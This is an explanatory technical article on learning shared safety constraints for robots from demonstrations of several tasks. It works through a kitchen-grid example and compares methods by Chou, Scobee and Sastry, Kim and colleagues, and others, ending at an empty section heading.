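# Learning shared safety constraints from demonstrations of several tasks and from questions to experts

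## Why demonstrations of one task leave a constraint ambiguous

Inverse constraint learning infers a rule from the behaviour of an expert who follows it. It is a form of learning from demonstration, in which engineers give a machine recordings of competent behaviour instead of programming that behaviour by hand. Much of that field, including its best-known branch, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's goal. Inverse constraint learning usually takes the goal as known and infers the limits within which the expert pursued it. Its main applications are in robotics and automated driving, where many important rules are unstated. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot. A friend who makes toast or cleans the dishes in someone else's kitchen will avoid breaking the plates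 without being asked. A robot needs to acquire this rule, and should follow it whatever the chore. A rule that holds in every task under consideration is a shared constraint.

### Rewards, policies and constraints

The usual model of such a chore is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, what it is holding), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores each action in each state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, that is, a sequence of states and actions, and the value of the policy is the total reward it collects on average:

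J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The constraint enters as a second function, c(s, a), which works as a cost. It might be 1 for an action that breaks a plate and 0 for any other, and J(π, c) is then the expected number of broken plates. The expert's problem is to

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance. If costs are never negative and δ is zero, the constraint is hard and no plate may ever break. A positive δ makes it soft: some runs may go over the limit provided that the average does not. A hard constraint amounts to an unsafe set, the states or state-action pairs that the robot must never enter.

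We can also describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Apart from a factor for the length of the task, J(π, r) is the occupancy of each pair times its reward, summed over all pairs, and J(π, c) is the same sum with c in place of r. Two constraints that differ only on pairs the expert never visits therefore give the expert the same J(π, c). Kim and colleagues note that it is then unclear how to choose between them.

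A ban on going near the plates and a penalty in the reward for doing so can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior in new surroundings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example. A path through some state earns 10, the best path around it earns 9, and the expert always goes around. A ban on the state explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the surroundings change so that the path around earns only 8, the ban still keeps the robot out, but under the penalty the path through the state nets 8.5 and the robot takes it.

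### What an untaken shortcut reveals

Suppose that an expert takes six steps to cross the kitchen when four would have been enough. If the expert wanted to save steps and could have taken the shorter route, a constraint probably ruled it out. Kim and colleagues similarly infer that behaviour is likely to be forbidden if it would have maximised the reward but the expert avoided it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already given this inference a stricter form in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, any trajectory with the same start and goal but a higher reward must break the unknown constraint, provided it obeys the machine's known limits. Their algorithm samples such trajectories and uses them as examples of unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate any. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the same idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without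 Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They fit a model of the machine's dynamics to the expert's movements, use it to generate variations with a higher reward, and treat those variations as infeasible.

A demonstration is tight if the expert could have gotten a higher reward without the constraint. If the expert takes the route that would be best even without the constraint, the demonstration shows only that this route is safe.

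Liu and colleagues explain that most methods assume the learner (the algorithm inferring the constraint) can observe the reward, because different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. For example, if the learner assumes the expert only wants to take as few steps as possible, but the expert also prefers to stay off a wet floor, the learner would mistake a detour around the wet floor for obedience to a constraint.

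It also needs an expert who is close to optimal. Suppose the expert's cost may exceed the best possible by up to a quarter. If a demonstration has a cost of 10, we can't conclude that a route with a cost of 9 is unsafe, because the expert may just have missed it. Only routes with a cost below 8 are certainly unsafe. Chou and colleagues point out that little can be learned if this margin is large enough. When people steered a car in a simulator, they treated any trajectory below 90 per cent of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, with the probability falling to zero between 90 and 100 per cent. Whether the expert must be close to optimal depends on the aim, however. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can become about as safe as the expert, with at least as much reward, even if the expert was not optimal. Their conditions for identifying the true constraint do require optimal experts.

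### Three gaps in one kitchen

Even when the reward is known and the expert is perfect, demonstrations of one task leave much about the constraint undetermined. For example, a robot works in a kitchen with four parallel aisles, A, B, C and D, each five tiles long. Counters separate the aisles, so the robot can change aisles only at the two ends. Its task is to carry a dish from C1, at the left end of aisle C, to C5, at the right end, in as few steps as possible. Going straight along aisle C takes four steps, a detour through B or D takes six, and a detour through A takes eight. A stack of plates stands on C3, the only tile that is off limits. The expert takes the detour through B every time.

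The demonstration shows that C1, C5 and the whole of aisle B are safe. It also shows that something in aisle C is unsafe, because the demonstrator avoided the direct route even though it is two steps shorter. Chou and colleagues stress that a learner can infer from an unsafe trajectory only that at least one of its states is unsafe. Here that could be C2, C3, C4 or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. Altering a demonstration at a single point can sometimes identify an unsafe state, because if the altered trajectory is better for the task, the one new state must be unsafe. No such alteration exists in this kitchen, since the shortcut replaces the whole detour at once.

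The expert's behaviour provides no information about aisle A. The route through it is longer, so a sensible expert would have avoided it whether or not the floor was covered in crockery.

Aisle D is harder to judge, because it is exactly as quick as B. The expert may avoid it because of a rule, or may just like walking past the window in aisle B. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) states the inference formally in a lemma. An action that the expert never takes violates the constraint if it would have earned more than the expert's own behaviour; if it would have earned the same or less, it is "non-critical" and needs no explanation. But in the paper's informal account of the same idea, a route must be a violation if it earns as much as the expert's and does not overlap with it. Aisle D would then count as forbidden even if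 the expert avoids it only because they like the window.

The learner can make two kinds of error. A spurious constraint prohibits something safe, such as entering aisle D, and a missed hazard is something unsafe that the inferred constraint allows. A learner that attributes the detour to C2 and treats C3 as safe has made both errors. Neither causes harm in the original task, where the robot takes aisle B as the expert did. In later tasks, however, a robot that treats aisle D as forbidden cannot fetch anything from it, and one that treats C3 as safe will eventually drive into the plates. Spurious constraints are easier to notice because the work does not get done, whereas a missed hazard may go unnoticed until something breaks. But spurious constraints can still make a robot nearly useless. In a simulated maze, a network that Kim and colleagues trained on demonstrations of a single task learned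 nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks they had in mind.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced a method that set the pattern for much later work. The approach of Chou and colleagues could identify which constraints were possible but offered no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry's method ranked them by how probable each one would make the demonstrations.

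They start from a nominal model, a Markov decision process with a known reward and without the unknown constraint. They assume that the expert is noisily optimal, so that the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constraint C removes some trajectories from that sum. This shrinks Z without changing the rewards of the demonstrations, so every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the trajectories with the highest total probability in the nominal model, without removing any demonstration.

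Without further restrictions, the best explanation under this rule is the absurd one that forbids every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, because each additional ban shrinks Z or leaves it unchanged. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry consider only elementary constraints, each of which bans a single state, action or feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds these one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next addition no longer improves the fit by more than a set threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution over trajectories matches that of the demonstrations and grows as the two differ more. A threshold of 0.1 worked well in their experiments.

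The precautions do not save the kitchen. Let each step cost 1, and leave aside routes that double back. Working through the algorithm by hand gives these values:

| Tiles forbidden | Probability of the expert's route through B | Fall in divergence from the latest ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | – |
| One in C | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| One in C, one in D | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| One in C, one in D, one in A | 1.00 | 0.13 |

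All three bans exceed the threshold of 0.1, though only aisle C contains a hazard. Within aisle C, banning any one of the three tiles removes the same route, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing C3 over its neighbours. A random choice among the three tiles would miss the plates two times out of three.

Scobee and Sastry found that the share of false constraints on a nine-by-nine grid fell as the number of demonstrations rose. But they drew those demonstrations from the same noisy model that the algorithm assumes, and an expert simulated this way splits its trips evenly between equally good routes. In the kitchen, it would soon walk down aisle D and show that the aisle is allowed. A person who takes aisle B out of habit might never do so, and a hundred more trips through aisle B would leave every number in the table unchanged.

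Both errors appeared when the researchers tested the algorithm. On the grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would have made that move anyway. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of the tiles that the obstacle covered, and it added three spurious ones elsewhere. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle, at the risk of more spurious tiles.

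Later methods did more to extend the approach to new problems than to remove this difficulty. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, applied it to environments in which actions have uncertain outcomes. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended it to continuous states and actions, using a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to be allowed. Liu and colleagues observe that forbidding everything outside the demonstrations is a trivial solution there too. The usual remedy is an extra term in the objective that favours small or sparse constraints. This helps prevent spurious constraints, but it also misses any hazard that the expert never had to go out of the way to avoid. Kim and colleagues describe another cause of over-caution. Many learning algorithms reward a policy for keeping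 some randomness, so the learner's policy occasionally visits every reachable state, and the easiest way to distinguish it from the expert is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. The resulting constraint rules out "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior".

The problem persists in recent work. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of expert on a six-by-six grid. One type preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but both had to avoid water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles only because neither type of expert had crossed them.

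The kitchen example lacks evidence from other errands. If the expert also has to fetch a pan from D3 and a jar from A3, then we know aisles A and D are open, whether or not the expert likes the window. If one errand goes from C1 to C2 and another from C5 to C4, both of those tiles are safe, and C3 is the only remaining explanation for the original detour. Such errands may occur in ordinary work, and Kim and colleagues rely on this when they fit a single constraint to demonstrations of many tasks. Alternatively, the learner can ask the expert. In a task query, the learner chooses what the expert should demonstrate. For example, the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and goal states so that the resulting demonstration reduces its uncertainty about the constraint. In a state query, the learner asks the expert directly whether C3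 is safe.

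## Ruling out candidate constraints with several demonstrated tasks

Each demonstrated kitchen task rules out some explanations of the expert's behaviour. Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint that holds across several tasks in 2018, and based their method on this process of elimination. The version space is the set of candidate constraints consistent with all the evidence, and its size shows how far the elimination has progressed.

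Each of the kitchen's 20 tiles may be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁰ candidate unsafe sets, about a million. The expert's trip through aisle B crosses seven tiles, which must all be safe, leaving 13 tiles in doubt and 2¹³ = 8,192 candidates. The shortcut along aisle C must contain a hazard. This eliminates the one-eighth of candidates in which C2, C3 and C4 are all safe, so 7,168 remain. If errands from C1 to C2 and from C5 to C4 then show that C2 and C4 are safe, C3 must be unsafe. The 1,024 remaining candidates differ only in which tiles of aisles A and D are unsafe.

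### Sampling cheaper trajectories

This kitchen is small enough that we can list the shortcuts by hand. But a car or a robot arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, and Chou and colleagues regard finding the shortcuts among them as the hardest part of the problem, because it amounts to planning the task again.

They describe a task as minimising a cost c(ξ) over trajectories ξ, which is the same as maximising a reward. The learner knows this cost, the start and the goal, all of which may change from task to task. It also knows the machine's dynamics and the limits of its controls. The only thing it does not know is the safe set, which is the same in every task. If ξ* is an optimal demonstration, the trajectories that must be unsafe are

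{ ξ : c(ξ) < c(ξ*), and ξ obeys the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal }

Because the inequality is strict, this set excludes routes with the same cost as the expert's, such as the one through aisle D. An expert who chooses aisle B simply because they like its window therefore does not cause a false ban.

The algorithm draws examples from the set by hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. It starts at the demonstration and picks a random direction. It then finds how far it can go in that direction before the trajectory exceeds the allowed cost or breaks a known limit, jumps to a random point within that range, and repeats. In the long run, the points spread evenly over all the lower-cost trajectories. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, solving a quadratic equation gives the two ends of the range.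 For a car, which cannot move sideways, the range may have gaps, so the algorithm has to shorten it by trial and error, which is much slower. On a laptop, 300,000 samples took about 12 minutes for the simplest system, whereas 10,000 samples took two hours for a simulated car.

### Varying one short piece

A long unsafe trajectory is weak evidence. If it crosses ten cells whose status is unknown, it eliminates only the candidates in which all ten are safe, which is one candidate in 1,024. With k unknown cells, it eliminates one in 2ᵏ, so the fraction eliminated grows exponentially as k falls.

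Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstration fixed and vary only a few consecutive points. If a lower-cost variation moves a single point, only that point's new position can violate the constraint, so one such variation can halve the version space. This works only if lowering the cost of one piece also lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, as it does when the total cost is the sum of the costs of each step.

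Some demonstrations, such as the detour in the kitchen, have no useful short variation. Other tasks can then rule out candidate constraints instead, because a cell that is a candidate in one task may lie on the demonstrated path of another.

### Testing each cell

The algorithm divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

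- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it crosses is 0;
- for every cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it crosses is at least 1.

Problems like this, with whole-number unknowns, are called integer programmes, and standard software can solve them. Because all the tasks impose conditions on the same variables, demonstrating an errand in one part of the kitchen can resolve an ambiguity left by another errand.

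The solver returns one member of the version space, which may be the wrong one. Listing every solution is usually impractical, so Chou and colleagues test the cells one at a time. They force a cell to be safe and run the solver again. If it finds no solution, the cell is unsafe in every remaining candidate, and the algorithm marks it as guaranteed unsafe. After the first trip in the kitchen, the solver can still make C3 safe by making C2 unsafe instead. Once other errands show that C2 and C4 are safe, the solver finds no solution in which C3 is safe, so the algorithm marks C3 as guaranteed unsafe.

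This test leaves many cells undecided, but a robot planning a route has to treat each one as safe or unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the programme, which picks the candidate that best fits a prior expectation. In their experiments, the score penalised differences between neighbouring cells, which favours compact hazards, and this version recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. It carries no guarantee, however, because its answer depends on the prior expectation being right.

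The cells can also represent ranges of a feature such as slope. In another experiment, a wheeled robot crossed hilly ground on which it would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The researchers divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005, and a single demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. One demonstration can reveal a lot about a constraint on slope because evidence from one spot applies to every other spot with the same slope.

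### Four demonstrations on a 5×5 grid

Chou and colleagues count the version space exactly in a grid of 25 cells. The robot can move in eight directions, and each task is to take the shortest path from a start to a goal. A U-shaped group of cells is off limits. The grid is small enough to list every trajectory shorter than the demonstrated one, without sampling.

| Demonstrations | Candidates left by safe evidence alone | Candidates left after adding unsafe trajectories |
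|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The numbers in the middle column are powers of two, and each exponent is the number of cells not yet known to be safe. The first demonstration cleared seven cells, which reduced the number of candidates from 2²⁵ to 2¹⁸. The second cleared six more, and the third and fourth cleared two each. After four demonstrations, 17 cells are known to be safe, and the other eight can be labeled safe or unsafe in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Safe demonstrations can never show that a cell is unsafe, so one of the 256 remaining candidates forbids nothing.

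By the second demonstration, the unsafe trajectories had cut 4,096 candidates to 48, and later unsafe trajectories ruled out no others. The third and fourth demonstrations each divide both columns by exactly four, which can only happen if each one cleared two cells that played no part in explaining any earlier shortcut and its own shortcuts added nothing new. These later demonstrations were still useful because they showed that four more cells were safe.

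All three remaining candidates mark six of the last eight cells as unsafe. Of the other two cells, one candidate marks both as unsafe, one marks only the first, and one marks only the second. Another task of the same kind cannot show which candidate is correct. It would have to produce either a demonstration that enters one of the two cells, which the expert will not give if both are unsafe, or a shortcut on which one of them is the only cell that could be unsafe. Chou and colleagues report that no start and goal yield such a shortcut. Any path that saves distance by entering one of the two cells also enters the other, or a cell that is certainly unsafe, so all three candidates explain equally well why the expert avoids it. Asking the expert about the two cells would show which candidate is correct.

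This ambiguity does little harm as long as the robot only has to find shortest paths between safe cells. If every shortcut through a doubtful cell also passes through another cell that might be unsafe, a robot that wrongly treats one doubtful cell as safe can't shorten its path by entering it. At worst it finds a path of equal length, and it can break the tie in favour of cells known to be safe. The ambiguity can cause problems when the cost changes. For example, a robot that also tries to avoid turns might do better by using a doubtful cell that no shortest path needed.

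### Only the edge of a hazard can be certain

Some parts of a hazard remain uncertain however many tasks the expert demonstrates. Let Δx be the furthest the machine can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that any state the method can show to be unsafe with certainty lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. If A is the unsafe set and A_l the part of it that can be learned with certainty,

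A_l ⊆ { x in A : the distance from x to the edge of A is at most Δx }

The learner can attribute a violation to one state only if every other state on the lower-cost trajectory is known to be safe. The states just before and after that state are then outside the hazard. The machine reaches it from one of them in a single step, so it can be no deeper than Δx inside the hazard. In continuous time, the step length shrinks to zero, and only the hazard's edge can be learned with certainty.

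Suppose a spill covers a three-by-three square of tiles, and the robot moves one tile at a time. The demonstrations may prove that the eight outer tiles are unsafe, but they can never prove it of the middle one. This hardly matters for this robot, since it would have to cross an outer tile to reach the middle. A faster robot that could pass over an outer tile in one move could land on the middle tile, and the spill is just as dangerous to it. A learned constraint can therefore be complete enough for the robot that gave the demonstrations but omit unsafe tiles that another robot could reach.

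In practice the method usually learns only part of this outer shell. With path length as the cost, it could not identify any cell along a long straight side of the obstacle as certainly unsafe, because no shorter path had exactly one state there. The two doubtful cells in the 5×5 grid are also part of the shell. Restrictive dynamics have a similar effect, since a machine with few ways to move between two points leaves few variations to sample. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the set of states guaranteed to be unsafe tends to be much smaller than the true unsafe set. Treating every other cell as safe will therefore miss many hazards.

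The opposite error, a spurious constraint, should not occur in the guaranteed set as long as the hazard is at least Δx thick. A thinner hazard could fall between two time steps, and the method might then attribute the violation to a nearby safe state. Dividing continuous motion into grid cells causes the same problem unless the algorithm checks every cell the trajectory crosses. The experiments did not enforce this, and in the simulated car test the algorithm marked a cluster of safe cells as unsafe. Some of the trajectories that scored better than the demonstrations had cut through the real obstacle and then passed through an area that no demonstration had visited. More demonstrations can correct such errors. When one crosses a wrongly marked cell, the algorithm drops the unsafe trajectory that conflicts with it.

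### Demonstrators who are not quite optimal

When the expert is imperfect, Chou and colleagues keep the slightly lower-cost trajectories as evidence but give them less weight. They let O(z) take any value between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the cell is unsafe. They also require the sum of O(z) along a lower-cost trajectory to be at least p, the probability that the trajectory is unsafe, instead of at least 1. In their driving simulator, p was one half for a trajectory whose cost was 95 per cent of the demonstration's.

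The people in this test had to steer around a box and between some trees. The method recovered the obstacles less accurately than in any other experiment. The researchers had expected this because some of the labels were bound to be wrong. The result also depends on the assumed probabilities. The demonstrations don't show how far a particular driver falls short of the best route, so someone has to supply that figure.

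### From grid cells to shapes

The grid is the method's main weakness. With ten divisions along each axis, a floor plan has 100 cells, but the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm need ten million. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape that a few numbers describe, such as the position and size of a box. The solver looks for numbers that put every demonstrated state outside the box and at least one state of every trajectory that scores better than a demonstration on the task's objective inside it. If imperfect demonstrations make this impossible, it finds the box that accounts for as many of the better-scoring trajectories as possible.

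The test for guarantees still applies, but the solver can now force a state to be either safe or unsafe. Each state is therefore classified as certainly unsafe, certainly safe or undecided, including states that no trajectory has visited. If two points are certainly inside a single box, so is every point on the line between them. The assumption about shape thus allows certainty about the interior of a hazard, which the grid method could never provide. The researchers tested the approach on a seven-jointed arm, a quadrotor and a robot that pushes objects across a surface.

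If the real hazard is not a box, the algorithm approximates it with several boxes, adding them until the solver finds a solution. If it stops with too few, the guarantees no longer hold. The data alone can never show that there are enough, because another hazard may lie where the demonstrators had no reason to go. The user can supply a generous upper limit on the number of boxes, but the algorithm can then establish much less with certainty. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) compares the two approaches with each other and with inverse reinforcement learning. It finds that a robot may behave unsafely if it learns the constraint as a penalty in its cost function.

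Another approach uses equations instead of sampled shortcuts. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that normally hold at any optimum of a constrained problem. They express the idea that if a small change would still improve the result, some constraint must be blocking it. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) search for constraints under which the demonstrations satisfy these conditions. The expert only has to choose a path that no small allowed change would improve, and the learner does not need to know the cost exactly.

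Demonstrations that touch the constraint are especially valuable. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, study constraints with straight boundaries and prove that in n dimensions the learner can recover such a boundary exactly from n linearly independent states that lie on it, much as two points determine a line. But the learner must know how many boundaries there are and which states touch them, which Papadimitriou and Li call a strong assumption. For the general case, they instead add one constraint at a time, according to how well it makes the demonstrations fit the KKT conditions.

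### Negative evidence from a learned model

The sampling methods need the machine's equations of motion or a simulator, and the KKT methods usually need the equations. The newer method by Zhang, Chou and colleagues needs neither. It combines the KKT conditions with artificial shortcuts and represents the constraint as a neural network, so users don't have to specify its shape in advance.

To obtain the shortcuts, the researchers first train a second network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. They take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, make 64 copies of it with random changes to the actions, and run each copy through the model. They also run the expert's original actions through the model for comparison. Since a change that pays off within 24 steps may be costly later, they add an estimate of the reward still available from the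 last state. The score of a sequence of actions u is

J(u) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²³r₂₃ + γ²⁴V(x₂₄)

where r₀ to r₂₃ are the rewards at each step, V(x₂₄) is the estimate for the final state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Copies that score higher than the expert's own actions become examples of infeasible behaviour. The machine never has to carry them out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every such copy breaks the constraint at some step if the model and the estimate are exact and the expert is globally optimal. If a copy never broke the constraint, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps, continued in the best permitted way, and done better than the optimum. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the copies against the true constraints of five simulated walking and running robots. Depending on the robot, between 92 and 100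 per cent of the selected copies contained a violation.

The labels on individual states in those copies are less reliable. The proof shows only that each copy contains at least one unsafe state, but training raises the network's average output over all the states, as if every one were unsafe. For a one-legged hopper with a limit on the angle of its foot, only 8 per cent of the selected copies were in violation after the first step, compared with 72 per cent at the last. The network therefore learns from some safe states labelled unsafe. The integer programme of 2018 avoided this problem by requiring only that at least one state on each shortcut be unsafe.

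The KKT part of the training partly corrects for this. It keeps the expert's states on the safe side of the boundary and uses the KKT conditions to help place that boundary. When the researchers trained the network on the artificial shortcuts alone, it rejected every transition in a large set of test recordings. With the KKT part alone, it was too permissive for four of the five robots. Combining the two came closest to the true constraints on average, but the network still accepted too few transitions for all five robots. For the hopper, it accepted 24 per cent, when the true constraints allowed 45 per cent.

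The researchers compared their method mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from expert recordings and from others that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and the true unsafe area, with 1 as a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Every method had to label the same 15 per cent of the maze as unsafe, so the scores show how well each one located the hazards but give little indication of how much it would forbid without that requirement. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time spent in forbidden areas fell in all four mazes, from 17 to 4 per cent in one and from 14 to 8 per cent in another.

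On the five robots, the new method reduced average violations by 35 to 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. A four-legged robot with a speed limit went from 88 violating steps in a thousand to 3, with a slightly lower reward. A two-legged walker went from 170 to 74, which is still high for a constraint meant to be a hard limit. When the researchers specified the form of the constraint and left only one number to learn, a single demonstration was sometimes enough. The method estimated one robot's position limit at −2.98, against a true value of −3, but estimated −2.05 for another robot with the same limit.

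The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the robots' final policies, the researchers also used 200,000 recorded transitions from imperfect behaviour, after filtering them with the learned constraint. In addition, all the demonstrations in a given maze or for a given robot pursued the same reward. A variation counts as negative evidence only if it scores better on that reward, so if the reward never leads the expert near a hazard, both the demonstrations and the artificial shortcuts will miss it. Only demonstrations with other goals would expose it.

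## Fitting one shared constraint to all tasks at once

Sampling shortcuts is practical on a small grid, but not for a simulated legged robot with 30 state variables and tasks of 1,000 steps. Kim and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) train policies instead. A policy trained only for reward will find the shortcuts, and the places it visits and the expert does not are the likely hazards. Their method, multi-task inverse constraint learning, makes this comparison for several tasks and fits a single constraint to all of them.

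### One constraint against many policies

Kim and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. On one side there is a policy π_k for each of K tasks, which maximises the task's reward r_k under the current constraint. On the other side is the constraint player, an algorithm that chooses one cost function c for all the tasks. If E_k is the expert's policy in task k, the two sides compete over the sum

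Σ_k { [J(E_k, r_k) − J(π_k, r_k)] + λ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(E_k, c)] }

The first bracket is how much more reward the expert earns than the learner. The second is how much more cost the learner incurs than the expert, and λ_k is the nonnegative weight on that difference in task k. The policies are chosen to make the sum small, and the constraint player chooses c to make it large. Since c appears only in the second bracket, the constraint player increases the sum most by putting a cost on whatever the learners do often and the experts do rarely. Putting a cost on what both do equally often does not change the sum.

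Each task needs its own penalty because crossing the same hazard can gain the robot more in one task than in another. In the kitchen, driving over the plates on C3 saves two steps on the way from C1 to C5. It saves six on an errand from C2 to C4, where the way round takes eight steps instead of two. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a penalty of 3 for entering C3 keeps the robot off the plates on the first errand but not on the second. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled demonstrations would learn a single penalty for all errands, and Kim and colleagues give this as the reason it is not enough.

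### The training loop

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Discard every candidate constraint that any of the experts violates, and start with one of those that remain.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. Switch to the candidate that best separates all the policies trained so far from the experts, adding up the differences over the tasks.
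4. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the constraint that does best on demonstrations held back for checking.

Step 2 is a loop of its own, known as constrained reinforcement learning. It starts with a price of zero, trains a policy on the combined reward r_k − λ_k c, measures the policy's cost, and updates the price:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η [J(π_k, c) − δ])

Here η is a step size and δ is the tolerance. The penalty weight rises when the policy's cost exceeds the tolerance and falls when the cost is lower. On the errand from C1 to C5, the robot keeps driving over C3 until the weight passes 2, then takes a detour. In practice, this rule tends to make the weight overshoot and oscillate. Kim and colleagues dampen the oscillation by also adjusting the weight based on the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. They save further training time by starting each policy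 as an imitation of the expert.

Step 3 has to consider the policies from every round, because the game could cycle if it considered only the latest ones. Once the robot had learned to avoid C3, the learner and expert would no longer differ on that tile, so the constraint would stop forbidding it and the robot would go back to driving over the plates. A penalty called a regulariser also keeps the constraint from changing abruptly between rounds.

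For a single task, Kim and colleagues guarantee that the learner matches the expert's reward and comes close to its safety. The reward guarantee holds because the single-task version sets the tolerance δ to the expert's own cost under the current constraint. The expert's policy is therefore always allowed, and the best allowed policy must earn at least as much. The safety guarantee relies on regret, which is how much better the constraint player would have done by playing the best fixed constraint from the start. If the learners had on average violated the true constraint much more than the expert did, playing the true constraint throughout would have scored well, and the regret would be large. Some algorithms guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds, and with these algorithms the excess violations must shrink too. The experiments use gradient training of a neural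 network, which has no such guarantee.

With several tasks, the tolerance is zero, because a new task has no expert whose cost could set the limit. If costs are never negative, the filter in step 1 then eliminates every constraint that forbids a tile crossed in even one demonstration, just as safe demonstrations did in the version space. Shah and colleagues apply the same rule by considering only states that no expert visited. But if one expert clips the plates on one errand, the filter discards the true constraint along with the spurious ones.

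In their experiments, Kim and colleagues use a softer version. The constraint is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1. They train it by regression, with a target of 1 for states that the learners visit and −1 for states that the experts visit. A network that forbids a state the expert visited now fits the data worse but is not ruled out. In theory, each task's data should be weighted by λ_k, but the researchers found that equal weights worked well enough.

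### How pooling removes a spurious ban

We can work out by hand what this regression does in the kitchen. Suppose the learners visit a tile L times and the experts visit it E times. The score that minimises the squared error is

(L − E) / (L + E)

or 0 if this is negative, since the network's output cannot go below 0. The score is 1 if only the learners visit the tile and 0 if both visit it equally often. A common cut-off is 0.5, and a tile exceeds it only if the learners visit it more than three times as often as the experts.

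On the errand from C1 to C5, the expert makes ten trips, all through aisle B. Suppose that of the learners' ten trips over all the rounds so far, four went along aisle C, three through B, two through D and one through A. The four other errands are from C1 to C2, from C5 to C4, to a pan on D3, and to a jar on A3. The robot approaches the pan and the jar from the left end of their aisles, and on each of these four errands the expert and the learner both make ten identical trips.

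| Tile | Visits on the first errand (learner, expert) | Score from the first errand alone | Visits on all five errands (learner, expert) | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 4, 0 | 1.00 | 14, 10 | 0.17 |
| C3 | 4, 0 | 1.00 | 4, 0 | 1.00 |
| C4 | 4, 0 | 1.00 | 14, 10 | 0.17 |
| D3 | 2, 0 | 1.00 | 12, 10 | 0.09 |
| A3 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 11, 10 | 0.05 |

In the data from the first errand alone, all five tiles look equally dangerous, although only C3 holds the plates. The expert's habit of using aisle B is specific to that errand. Once the data are pooled, the expert's visits to the other four tiles on other errands far outweigh that habit's effect on their scores. C3 keeps its full score because the expert never goes there on any errand.

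Enforcing a mistaken ban also tends to produce evidence against it. For example, if the current constraint wrongly forbids D3 and none of the learner's ten trips to the pan reaches it, the learners visit D3 2 times in total and the experts 10 times. The score for D3 then drops to 0, and the ban disappears in the next round.

The sum in the theoretical game would not remove the ban on D3 by itself. It counts only the difference in visits, and the learners still crossed D3 two more times than the experts did, so the constraint player would still gain a little by forbidding it. In the theory, the filter removes the ban. Neither version can clear tiles that no expert has crossed. D4 and D5, beyond the pan, keep a score of 1 unless the network generalises from their neighbours, and that could just as easily spread a ban to safe tiles.

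### Why separate constraints are hard to combine

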